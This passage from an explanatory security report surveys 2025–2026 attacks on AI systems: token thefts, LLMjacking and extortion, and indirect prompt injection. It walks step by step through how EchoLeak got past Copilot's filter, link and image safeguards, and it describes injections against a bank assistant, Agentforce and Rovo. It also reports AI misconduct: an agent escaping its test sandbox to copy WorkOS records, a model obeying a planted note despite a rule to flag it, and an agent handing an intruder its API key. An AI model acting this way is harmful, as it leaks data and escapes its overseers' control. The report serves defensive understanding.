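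The June 2026 theft at Klue, a Canadian company that sells market intelligence to sales teams, is good evidence for this view. In Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), its chief executive describes an attack much like the one on Salesloft. On June 11, someone used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that handled Klue's connections to other products. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens, including those for Salesforce, and the attack did not involve any AI function.

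Salesforce warned Klue on June 12, and Klue shut down the affected programs the same morning, but the attackers had already copied a great deal of data. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* cites the security company ReliaQuest, which found that the attackers had sent nearly 1,000 queries in one 15-minute burst. Their victims included security companies such as Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf. The attackers got in with a credential that was apparently left over from a connection Klue had tried out and abandoned.

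It is unclear how many of Klue's customers lost data. Huntress (2026) reports that a separate, unidentified party threatened to publish a list of nearly 200 companies, but Huntress could not verify the claim. Some victims found out late. ControlUp, a software company, told its customers by email on June 26 that it had learned only that day that its Salesforce data had been accessed (*Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

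Some people argue that the AI cases are new because AI products ask for unusually broad access. A scheduling program needs access to a calendar, while an agent that writes reports, answers email and updates records needs to read and change data in several applications. Its user may not know in advance which ones, so clicking "Allow All" is the easiest choice. Arcade, an agent security company, blames the Vercel incident on this kind of consent and on what it calls "OAuth hoarding", in which one AI service holds many people's tokens.

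Arcade has a commercial interest in this argument, and the evidence for it is thin. Context.ai is the only case in which the companies' own notices describe unusually broad permissions, and Vercel could have used its settings to stop an employee from granting them. Products without agents can also reach a lot of data. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, lists nine outside services that Klue's product could connect to, including Google Drive, Slack, SharePoint and Zoom. Settling the question would require comparing the permissions requested by AI products with those requested by similar products without AI, which none of these accounts does.

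The Fireworks case is a better reason to treat AI vendors differently, because of what they store. A vendor that runs models for other companies receives the full text of those companies' user prompts and agent activity, including information people would not normally enter in a sales database. Cursor's records contained working credentials, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or API key they had pasted into a chat.

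## Can hidden instructions hijack the AI assistants used in daily business work?

Indirect prompt injection does not require stolen credentials, which the attackers used in the Drift, Context.ai and Fireworks thefts. The attacker sends a company some text, and an assistant that already has access to the company's data reads the text and acts on it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that this works against widely used products, but far fewer crimes of this kind are known.

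### Why a model can treat an email as an instruction

Most software can keep commands apart from data. The standard defense against SQL injection, for instance, sends the database its command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. Larkmoor's model received Dana's email and the company's instructions as one stream of text, and any part of it could affect the output.

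Developers can label outside text and train a model to ignore commands inside it. Training makes the model less likely to follow those commands but cannot guarantee that it won't. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

The planted text may also take effect long after it arrives. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats planting and activation as separate stages that can happen at different times and in different parts of a system. An email sent to Larkmoor in March could sit unread until June, when an employee asks the company's assistant a question and its search retrieves the email.

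### The three conditions for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison (2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through hidden instructions: access to private data, exposure to the attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

Larkmoor's support assistant meets all three. It can look up customers' records, it reads email from strangers, and it sends replies without an employee checking them. A stranger could write in about a broken chair and hide a request for Dana's address in the message. If the model followed the request, the assistant would send the stranger her address in an ordinary reply.

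Removing any one condition prevents the theft. An assistant that can read only published product manuals has no private data to leak. If it reads only text written by trusted staff, outsiders cannot give it instructions. If it cannot send anything, the data stays inside the company.

The last condition is easy to overlook because an assistant can send data out without an email account. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and whoever runs the site can read that text in their records. An attacker can therefore tell an assistant to put private data into a link to the attacker's site and wait for the user to click it. Willison had seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products by June 2025.

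### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and other company data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that they could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, was "zero-click", meaning that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it. They only had to keep using Copilot as usual.

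Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, go through the attack step by step and show how the researchers got past each one:

1. A filter checked incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions so that the email looked harmless to it.
2. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer a question, the instructions directed the model to put private data into a link. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them.
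3. The employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers used an image instead, because a browser contacts an image's address automatically in order to display it.
4. The browser would load images only from approved sites. The researchers sent the request through an approved address belonging to Microsoft Teams, which passed it on.

The first two safeguards worked by recognising particular wording or formatting, so a rewritten attack could get past them. The approved list was stronger because it did not depend on recognising an attack, but it included a Microsoft service that could forward requests elsewhere.

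The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, according to Information Security Buzz. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

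### Three more ways out of Copilot

The fix closed the route Aim Labs had found, but Copilot still read outsiders' text alongside private data. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and on December 3, 2026, the same team published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot (Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*). Like EchoLeak, each began with an email the victim never had to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the attacks extracted data and when Microsoft fixed each flaw.

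| Copilot feature | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Code escaped the network limits on its test area and contacted an outside server | September 17 |
| Creating Office and PDF files | A new file contained a link with private data in it, which Microsoft's systems opened while processing the file | November 11 |
| Showing images | Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained private data | November 15 |

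All three features are useful to employees, and Microsoft would have had to anticipate that each could also be used to send data out. Microsoft's injection filter blocked none of the attacks. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in concluding that "too little progress has been made", but Microsoft's decision to fix all three flaws supports the findings themselves.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took from about four weeks to three and a half months to fix them. Cato knows of no customer who lost data in that time.

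Varonis, a data-security company, found another way to reach Copilot's data. Its attack, called SearchLeak, worked against Copilot's enterprise search after one click on a link. The Next Web points out that this version of Copilot was supposed to have stronger protections than the personal one, which Varonis had attacked in a similar way before.

### A bank, a sales agent and an IT help desk

Copilot is not unusually vulnerable. Other researchers have attacked assistants for customer service, sales and IT support, using whatever text outsiders could get those assistants to read.

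*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description with the rest and displayed a personalised phishing message. The message would have appeared inside the bank's own app, where people have good reason to trust what they read.

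The attacker wanted to show the customer a message, and the assistant's ordinary reply did that without needing a way to send data out. Removing the ability to send data out, one of the conditions on Willison's list, therefore protects against data theft by the assistant but not against an assistant that misleads its user. At two cents each, transfers to 1,000 customers would cost the attacker €20.

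Reco, which sells security for SaaS products, tested a sales agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform by planting a false "routing note" in a potential customer's record. The agent's instructions were to treat such records as data, never follow commands inside them, and flag any commands it found. The model, Anthropic's Fable, followed the note anyway and looked up a different company's deals while preparing a follow-up message.

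Reco counted the look-up as a successful attack. A clear written rule did not stop the model, but a thief would also have needed to get the results out of Salesforce. A salesperson who read the draft before sending it might have prevented that.

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works with Jira, which many IT departments use for support tickets, and with Confluence, which holds shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test attack that sent tickets and documents from both to a server the testers controlled, without the user clicking anything. The attack also got around a setting that lets an organisation control Rovo's web searches, so a company that used the setting to keep data in would have been less safe than it believed.

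Rovo had a second flaw, called RovoBlast, which let an attacker extract company data with one specially made link. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian has fixed it.

### What criminals have tried

Criminals' known attempts are more modest. For example, some phishing emails contain text that is invisible to the recipient but meant to confuse an AI mail filter. CrowdStrike calls this experimentation and judges that such techniques do not yet work consistently. That judgement is based on evidence from 2025, so it may not hold for attacks later in 2026.

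Another example is the text about biological and nuclear weapons that Google reported in September 2026. It was probably meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyze a malicious file. SiliconANGLE reports that the text appeared in malware loaders, small programs that bring in the rest of an attack.

For either trick, the attacker only needs the model to read some text. Neither requires access to private data or a way to send it out, and the theft itself happens by older means, such as a fake login page or a password-stealing program. Adding the text takes almost no effort, and the attacker is usually no worse off if it fails.

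*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that some criminals were developing injection tools for use against AI agents, though developing such tools is still some way from using them to steal from a company.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal stealing a company's data by injecting instructions into an everyday business assistant. The nearest case involved Cline, a coding tool. According to Adnan Khan, somebody used his published injection method against the agent that read bug reports.

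### How often injections succeed in tests

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards, and some of these cards now include success rates for prompt injection. Most of the published figures below are for Anthropic's models. Gray Swan, a security company, runs one of the main outside tests.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
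| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Limited coding task, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
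| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 system card, and The Decoder reports the general Gray Swan results. Success rates are comparable only within a single test, because the attacks may differ between tests.

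On the general Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in a later system card that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on the external test for indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026) finds a similar improvement in coding, where adaptive attacks, which change in response to earlier failures, succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5.

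Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the task. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding task but often followed hidden instructions when it operated a screen, where it had to read whatever appeared. Added safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, but an attacker was still likely to succeed.

Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 129 independent trials is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% (three divided by 129). New attacks may also differ from those tested.

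These figures describe models, but companies buy products built around them. Copilot's safety depended on its model, email filter, handling of links and list of approved sites. A product's design can stop a theft even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, or it can allow a rare lapse to cause a large loss.

### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails.

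| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |

If each malicious email to Larkmoor had a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who sent one a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one success within a year.

The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent, and the Opus 4.5 results do not fit it. At a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38.2% after 10 attempts and 99.2% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition still helped the attacker a great deal.

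A likely reason is that some tasks or defences are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might have a 10% chance of success per attempt against half of all assistants and no chance against the rest. The average success rate for one attempt would be 5%. After 100 attempts on each assistant, the attacker would have broken nearly all of the vulnerable half, so the overall rate would level off near 50%.

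A single percentage is therefore ambiguous unless readers know what it measures. If 0.41% were the chance of success for each attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it were the share of targets compromised at any point during 200 attempts, the attacker would almost always fail.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many companies. If each of 1,000 companies had a 2% chance of being breached within 15 attempts, the attacker would get into about 20 of them on average. The result of a single campaign could be far from 20 if the companies all use the same assistant with the same weakness, because an email that works against one may work against almost all of them, as EchoLeak could have done. In that case, the vendor can also protect them all with one fix.

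Real attackers face limits that a test may not include. They often cannot see how an assistant responded to a failed email, and repeated attempts may set off an alarm. But they can buy the same product and practise on their own account before they email a victim.

### Why are there so many demonstrations and so few known thefts?

Criminals have easier ways to break in than hidden instructions. CrowdStrike found that attackers used valid accounts in 35% of cloud incidents in 2025. It also counted 563% more incidents involving fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the "prove you are human" tests on websites and trick people into installing malware. Attackers can use these methods without studying how a particular assistant handles links or images. The Drift thieves had stolen tokens, so they could query Salesforce directly and didn't need a model to follow their instructions.

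Researchers and criminals have different incentives. A company that sells AI security gains publicity by demonstrating a new attack on a famous product, even if criminals would find the attack slow and unreliable. The number of demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to the number of crimes.

Some thefts may have gone unnoticed. An employee who asked Copilot a question during an EchoLeak attack could have received a normal-looking answer, and the stolen data would have left through a Microsoft address. In the attack that used Bing, Microsoft's servers made the outside request, so the company's network records might have shown nothing unusual. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes a Varonis test in which the security software on the victim's computer did not detect the theft, and the attack continued after the user closed the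 chat.

Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is some evidence, because Microsoft can see activity on its own servers that its customers cannot. Cato's statement about its three newer attacks is weaker evidence, because Cato has no comparable view of all Copilot customers. Secrecy also explains the lack of known spying cases better than the lack of known extortion cases, because extortionists tell victims about the theft in order to get paid, which gives the victims a reason to investigate how it happened.

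Defences probably explain part of the gap too. The newer models follow injected instructions less often, and vendors have fixed the publicised flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them. But Microsoft's injection filter stopped neither EchoLeak nor the three attacks a year later, and the evidence for many other protections is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard protects against a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these claims (42%), and rarely found strong protection.

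Of these explanations, the one with the most evidence is that criminals have easier routes, which they demonstrably use at scale. The low number of known thefts therefore depends on those alternatives as well as on the assistants' security. If companies get better at protecting tokens and passwords, criminals will have more reason to send emails containing instructions that an assistant will follow, and the tools that Underhill reported would make this easier to try.

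## What do attackers gain, and who are they?

Most of the compromises of software packages, gateways and vendors ended with attackers copying secrets. A secret is valuable only for the access it gives, which could be to another company's network, a model billed per request, powerful computers, or files whose owner would pay to keep them private.

### Secrets that lead to more secrets

Other criminal groups buy the AI credentials that UNC6780 steals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on Google's September 2026 findings. A company whose credentials are stolen may therefore face a second attacker with different aims.

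Some thieves hold very large collections of stolen secrets. Google found a server running a program called Recon, which soon became a working dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 of them, including keys for cloud and AI services. One careless company can lose hundreds of secrets, so there were probably far fewer victims than secrets.

Attackers can also use one victim's machines to steal from others. In a campaign Mandiant investigated, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud account, then built AI agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and fixed problems and switched IP addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate.

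### Running models at someone else's expense

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The name is modelled on cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig dates the first documented cases to mid-2024, when attackers copied cloud credentials during break-ins and then checked which AI models the credentials could reach.

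Mandiant has since investigated several cases, which it and Google Threat Intelligence Group describe in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google, 2026). Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and for some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the attacker (*Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million*, The Hacker News, 2026). These are the worst cases, so they do not show what a typical victim loses. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists victims in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

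The attackers most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. Large cloud providers sell AI models alongside storage and databases, so a credential created for another purpose may also let an attacker run a model if its permissions are broad. For example, a group that Google calls UNC6993 entered a company's cloud through a misconfigured service account key and then gained access to a model.

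UNC6993 also tricked individual users with a page that looked like an application form for joining a group of LLM users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and had them copy a block of data from it into the form. The data included a token showing that the visitor had already logged in, which let the attackers use the account without a password or a second login check.

Besides running models, many of the attackers copied source code to look for passwords, searched databases and access logs for further credentials, and created temporary logins for more powerful accounts. A sudden AI bill may therefore be the first visible sign of a wider break-in.

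#### Testing, pooling and selling access

An attacker with many stolen keys must first find out which ones work and what they can run. Automated programs can do this quickly, as a second attack on LiteLLM showed in October 2026.

In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October, an unidentified attacker used the key to reach the tool, took a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, and released a version of LiteLLM containing a credential stealer. That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target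 users*.

Working keys are easier to sell as a pool. A reseller can put many stolen keys behind one gateway, much as Larkmoor does with the keys it pays for, and give each customer a single address and login. The gateway can spread requests across the keys, so each victim's bill rises less sharply, and switch to another key when a victim cancels one.

Some criminals divide this work between them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security found a chain of three parties doing this and named it Operation Bizarre Bazaar (Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*). The three parties found AI servers and MCP servers exposed to the internet, checked that the access worked, and sold it. Criminals can therefore sell access to a company's model server without stealing a key if the server is open without a login.

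Buyers of stolen keys get a low price and some protection from being identified. AI providers ban accounts caught breaking the rules, but requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the victim. If the provider notices the abuse, it may suspend the victim's account, while the buyer moves to another key.

The victim's bill is a poor measure of what the thief earned. In March 2026, thieves stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and over three weeks used credits that would have cost about $600,000. If they had resold all that use at a tenth of the normal price, they would have earned about $60,000. METR lost less than $600,000 because the provider had given it the credits for free (The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026)).

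The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day, yet METR did not notice it immediately. It often runs very large experiments and had set no spending limit. A small firm like Larkmoor, with a steady bill of a few hundred dollars a month, could spot the same theft much more easily, provided somebody checked the bill before the end of the month.

#### What 200,000 requests might cost

CrowdStrike (2026) reports a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Their cost depends mostly on how long the requests and answers were.

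Providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The bill is

*N* × (*r* × *p* + *w* × *q*) ÷ 1,000,000

where *N* is the number of requests, *r* and *w* are the tokens read and written per request, and *p* and *q* are the prices in dollars per million tokens read and written.

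The estimates below use 200,000 requests and assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. List prices differ widely between models, and each bill would change in proportion. The estimates also assume that one company paid for everything, the provider accepted every request, and no discount or spending limit applied.

| Type of request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Estimated bill |
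|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a key works | 20 | 10 | $70 |
| An ordinary question and answer | 1,000 | 500 | $3,500 |
| One step by a coding agent | 20,000 | 2,000 | $30,000 |

The highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest, so the number of requests alone is a poor guide to the damage. The provider may also have refused many of the requests, since the campaign sent nearly 1,700 a second, more than many accounts are allowed to send. Providers generally don't charge for refused requests.

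At the same prices, Google's figures are easy to believe. An ordinary question would cost 1.75 cents, so a thief would have to send about 5.7 million to run up $100,000. Spread over a day, that is 66 requests a second, or about 4% of the rate CrowdStrike reported. A reseller with many customers could plausibly reach that rate, and a few customers running coding agents could run up the same bill with far fewer requests.

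#### Northflank, Trigger.dev and WorkOS

Three companies that supply services to software developers disclosed break-ins between October 30 and November 2, 2026. Arghire covered them together as AI-linked breaches on November 4, but only Northflank reported misuse of customers' AI keys.

On October 30, Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, told customers to assume that an attacker had decrypted all their environment variables, and to replace every key. It then added that users had reported "unauthorised use of AI API keys supplied to the Northflank platform". Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), which quotes the company's status page, describes a fast response in which engineers looked at an alert a minute after it arrived at 11:43 UTC and made a first repair at 12:02. The attacker may already have had the keys by then, so customers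 still had to cancel them at each AI provider. As of November 1, Northflank had not disclosed how the attacker got in or how many customers were affected.

Trigger.dev runs scheduled tasks and AI agents for developers. Its chief technology officer reports in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) that an attacker read the environment variables of some customer organisations. The variables may have included AI keys, but the notice does not mention any such keys or their misuse. The timing and type of data resemble those in the Northflank case, but this is not enough to show that the same attacker was responsible.

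The third case turned out to be something else. WorkOS, which supplies login systems to other software companies, reported in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that someone had entered an internal tool used by its sales staff and that the company had found signs of an AI-assisted attack framework. It linked the incident to a wider rise in intrusions by AI agents.

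Four days later, WorkOS corrected the account in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). A security researcher had been testing an AI agent's hacking ability with a framework called ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. It found the sales tool on the open internet, got in with a weak credential that WorkOS had meant only for development work, and later copied records in bulk. The agent first got in on October 25, but WorkOS didn't notice until October 30, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

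The agent took contact details, customer histories and excerpts from sales and support conversations. It did not steal AI access, so the case was not LLMjacking. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which makes the explanation credible. The only evidence that the researcher deleted all the data and shared none of it is the researcher's word.

### Computing power

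Attackers can also use a victim's computers to run models, mine cryptocurrency or do other heavy computation. In April 2026, someone used an exposed GitHub token to start machines with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at the victim's expense. The intruder who entered Fireworks AI's development machines on October 24 ran an unauthorised program, according to Greig, but its purpose is unclear.

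Mining cryptocurrency is the older way to make money from stolen computing power. In the LiteLLM and Kestra cases that Gund and Maniath investigated for Microsoft, the attackers prepared or ran mining software (*When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, 2026).

Spies may have a different reason to take over computers. Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of installing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in victims' cloud accounts. The victim pays for the computing, and the group's questions never reach a commercial AI provider that might be watching for misuse. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* notes that detection then depends more on the victim's own cloud security.

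Such groups benefit from avoiding a provider because it cannot disable a model running on a machine it doesn't control. When another group with suspected links to China used Google's Gemini to design an automated system for probing networks, Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

### Stolen models, prompts and research

Some attackers want the AI system itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes cases of extortion over stolen models, prompts and source code in the second quarter of 2026. The victims were in North America and Europe and included pharmaceutical companies.

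The healthcare company among them lost drug research along with its model. Drug research is valuable with or without AI, so the case does not show how much the threat to publish the model added to the pressure to pay.

A second case is better evidence that AI material is itself useful for extortion. IT Brief describes an attack on a company that generates media with AI. The thieves took its source code, prompts, skills, model scripts and secrets, then tried to extort it. A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but has no such remedy once its prompts are published. If its product is largely another firm's model plus carefully written instructions, a competitor could use those instructions to copy much of what customers pay for.

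This kind of extortion would pose little threat to Larkmoor. Its prompts are instructions to a model for answering questions about broken furniture, and no competitor would pay much for them. Thieves could demand far more for its customer records, but they could have done that before Larkmoor used AI.

Attackers can extort a victim by threatening to publish stolen files. Unlike the ransomware that criminals installed through Langflow in 2025, this does not require locking the victim out of anything. Good backups can restore encrypted files, but they cannot prevent an attacker from publishing stolen ones.

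#### UNC6508 and research institutions

UNC6508 spied on American and Canadian research institutions from September 2023 to November 2025 and stayed in some networks for more than a year. Google's September report describes it as targeting proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions.

AI was one of several interests for UNC6508. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* also lists defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare programmes and medical research. It is reasonable to describe the group as a long-running spying operation that included AI among its subjects, either from the start or later, but the evidence does not support calling it a group devoted to stealing AI.

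Extortion victims find out about the theft, but a research institution may never learn which model or training method a foreign competitor copied.

### Could an intruder put the company's own AI to work?

Company assistants are built to search large amounts of internal data quickly, which would also be useful to a thief. Suppose an intruder steals a Larkmoor manager's login. Instead of opening thousands of files, the intruder could ask the company's assistant where the payroll passwords are, which customers spend the most, or which contracts contain penalties for a data breach. The assistant would search everything the manager was allowed to see, including files she had forgotten or should never have had permission to open.

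This might also be harder to notice, because an assistant may read many documents to answer one ordinary question, whereas a person who opens 5,000 documents in an hour looks suspicious. To detect the theft, Larkmoor would need records of the questions asked as well as the files opened, and someone would have to recognise that a question was odd for that employee.

In Mandiant's commissioned tests, testers got an agent to list its internal tools just by asking, which shows that part of this is possible. Real attackers have used AI tools more narrowly. The malware in the Nx packages prompted coding assistants to find wallets and keys on developers' computers, and some complied. In the METR theft, the intruder asked an agent for its own API key.

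In METR's case, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server protected by a Google login. A flaw in an AI-written app on the server silently switched the login off, leaving the agents' control page open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI. The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, which limited what the agent could expose.

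At METR, the agent saved the intruder from having to find one key on one server. Another intruder tried to use the agent on a decoy run by the security company Sekoia. These cases show that attackers who find an agent think of asking it for help. They don't show anyone using a company's assistant to search all its email and contracts, which would be a much larger gain.

### The attackers and their motives

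Criminals seeking money carry out most of the attacks on AI systems described here. State-backed groups use many of the same methods, so investigators cannot determine the motive from a poisoned package or stolen key alone. They infer it from what the attacker does next, such as selling a credential, sending a ransom demand or quietly copying research for two years.

Attacker names also do not always identify distinct groups. Google uses "UNC" for activity it has not fully classified, so activity under a UNC label may later turn out to be part of a larger group's operations.

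| Attacker | Suspected link | What it took or sought | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6780 | Criminal | Secrets from build pipelines and credentials for AI tools | Money, partly through resale |
| UNC6993 | Not established | Access to companies' and individuals' AI accounts | Use or sale of models |
| Operation Bizarre Bazaar | Criminal | Exposed AI and MCP servers | Sale of access |
| Fireworks AI's intruder | Criminal | Secrets, billing records, datasets and parts of models | Money |
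| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | North Korea | Entry to cryptocurrency firms through developers' tools | Probably money |
| STARDUST CHOLLIMA | North Korea | Entry through 131 Mastra packages | Unclear |
| UNC6508 | China | AI, military and medical research, and computing power | Espionage |

Sellers of access make it hard to tell one group of criminals from another. The person who steals a key, the person who checks it and the person who runs up the bill may never meet. Cancelling the key stops all of them from using it, but arresting one reseller leaves the thieves free to supply another.

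Some criminals don't use AI-specific methods. CrowdStrike describes two groups, CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER, that take over the single login employees use for all their SaaS applications and then copy the data. In one case, SNARKY SPIDER stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. If the company has connected an AI service to that login, the attackers may reach it too, even if they weren't looking for it.

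North Korean groups often behave like profit-seeking criminals even when they work for the state. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE targeted cryptocurrency firms, which suggests that it wanted money. The motive behind the Mastra packages is less certain, because developers who use an AI framework may hold cryptocurrency, company secrets or both.

Some attackers now target organizations to get access to the most capable models. In May 2026, two months after the theft of its key, METR faced a sustained campaign that it attributes to attackers who probably wanted money and were trying to reach frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and OAuth tokens, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent phishing messages to staff. They also briefly probed a database page that METR had exposed by mistake. The page had a flaw that could have revealed unpublished test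 data, but METR found no sign that the attackers discovered it. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it.

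## How are these campaigns observed, and what do the counts show?

METR published a detailed account of the attacks on its systems, but few victims do this. Most of what outsiders know about attacks on AI comes from companies that sell security software, investigate break-ins or run models, and each can see only some of the places an attacker passes through.

### Evidence from victims and AI providers

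Security companies collect telemetry, the activity records their software sends back from customers' machines and cloud accounts. These records let Gund and Maniath follow an intruder's commands on a LiteLLM gateway. In the RAGFlow case, the records were not detailed enough to show which flaw the attackers had used.

A security company has no telemetry from machines that don't run its software, and CrowdStrike describes ransomware groups that seek out unmonitored machines to work from. An AI gateway that a product team set up without telling the security department may well be unmonitored. Telemetry can also be hard to interpret. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, so analysts often had to judge whether a valid login or a routine command came from an intruder.

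Incident responders get a fuller picture because the victim gives them its logs and lets them question staff. When CrowdStrike helped companies that had lost data through Drift, it found that in one case the attacker had also tried to break into cloud user accounts, using credentials that probably came from the stolen records. But a company calls responders only after it notices a problem, and usually only if the problem justifies the cost. Larkmoor would call for help if someone stole its customer database, but it might never notice someone mining cryptocurrency on a forgotten test server.

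Victims' public notices vary widely in detail. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, from Fireworks AI on October 6 to Northflank on October 30. In early November they added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack, none of which had explained the attackers' methods or published technical traces that other companies could search for.

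Read and McCarthy describe the wave as a series of attacks by AI agents that led to large-scale LLMjacking. A list of dates cannot show that the same people carried out the attacks, or that every case fits this description. WorkOS also linked its October break-in to a wider rise in intrusions by AI agents, but then learned that the intruder was a researcher's test agent that had escaped.

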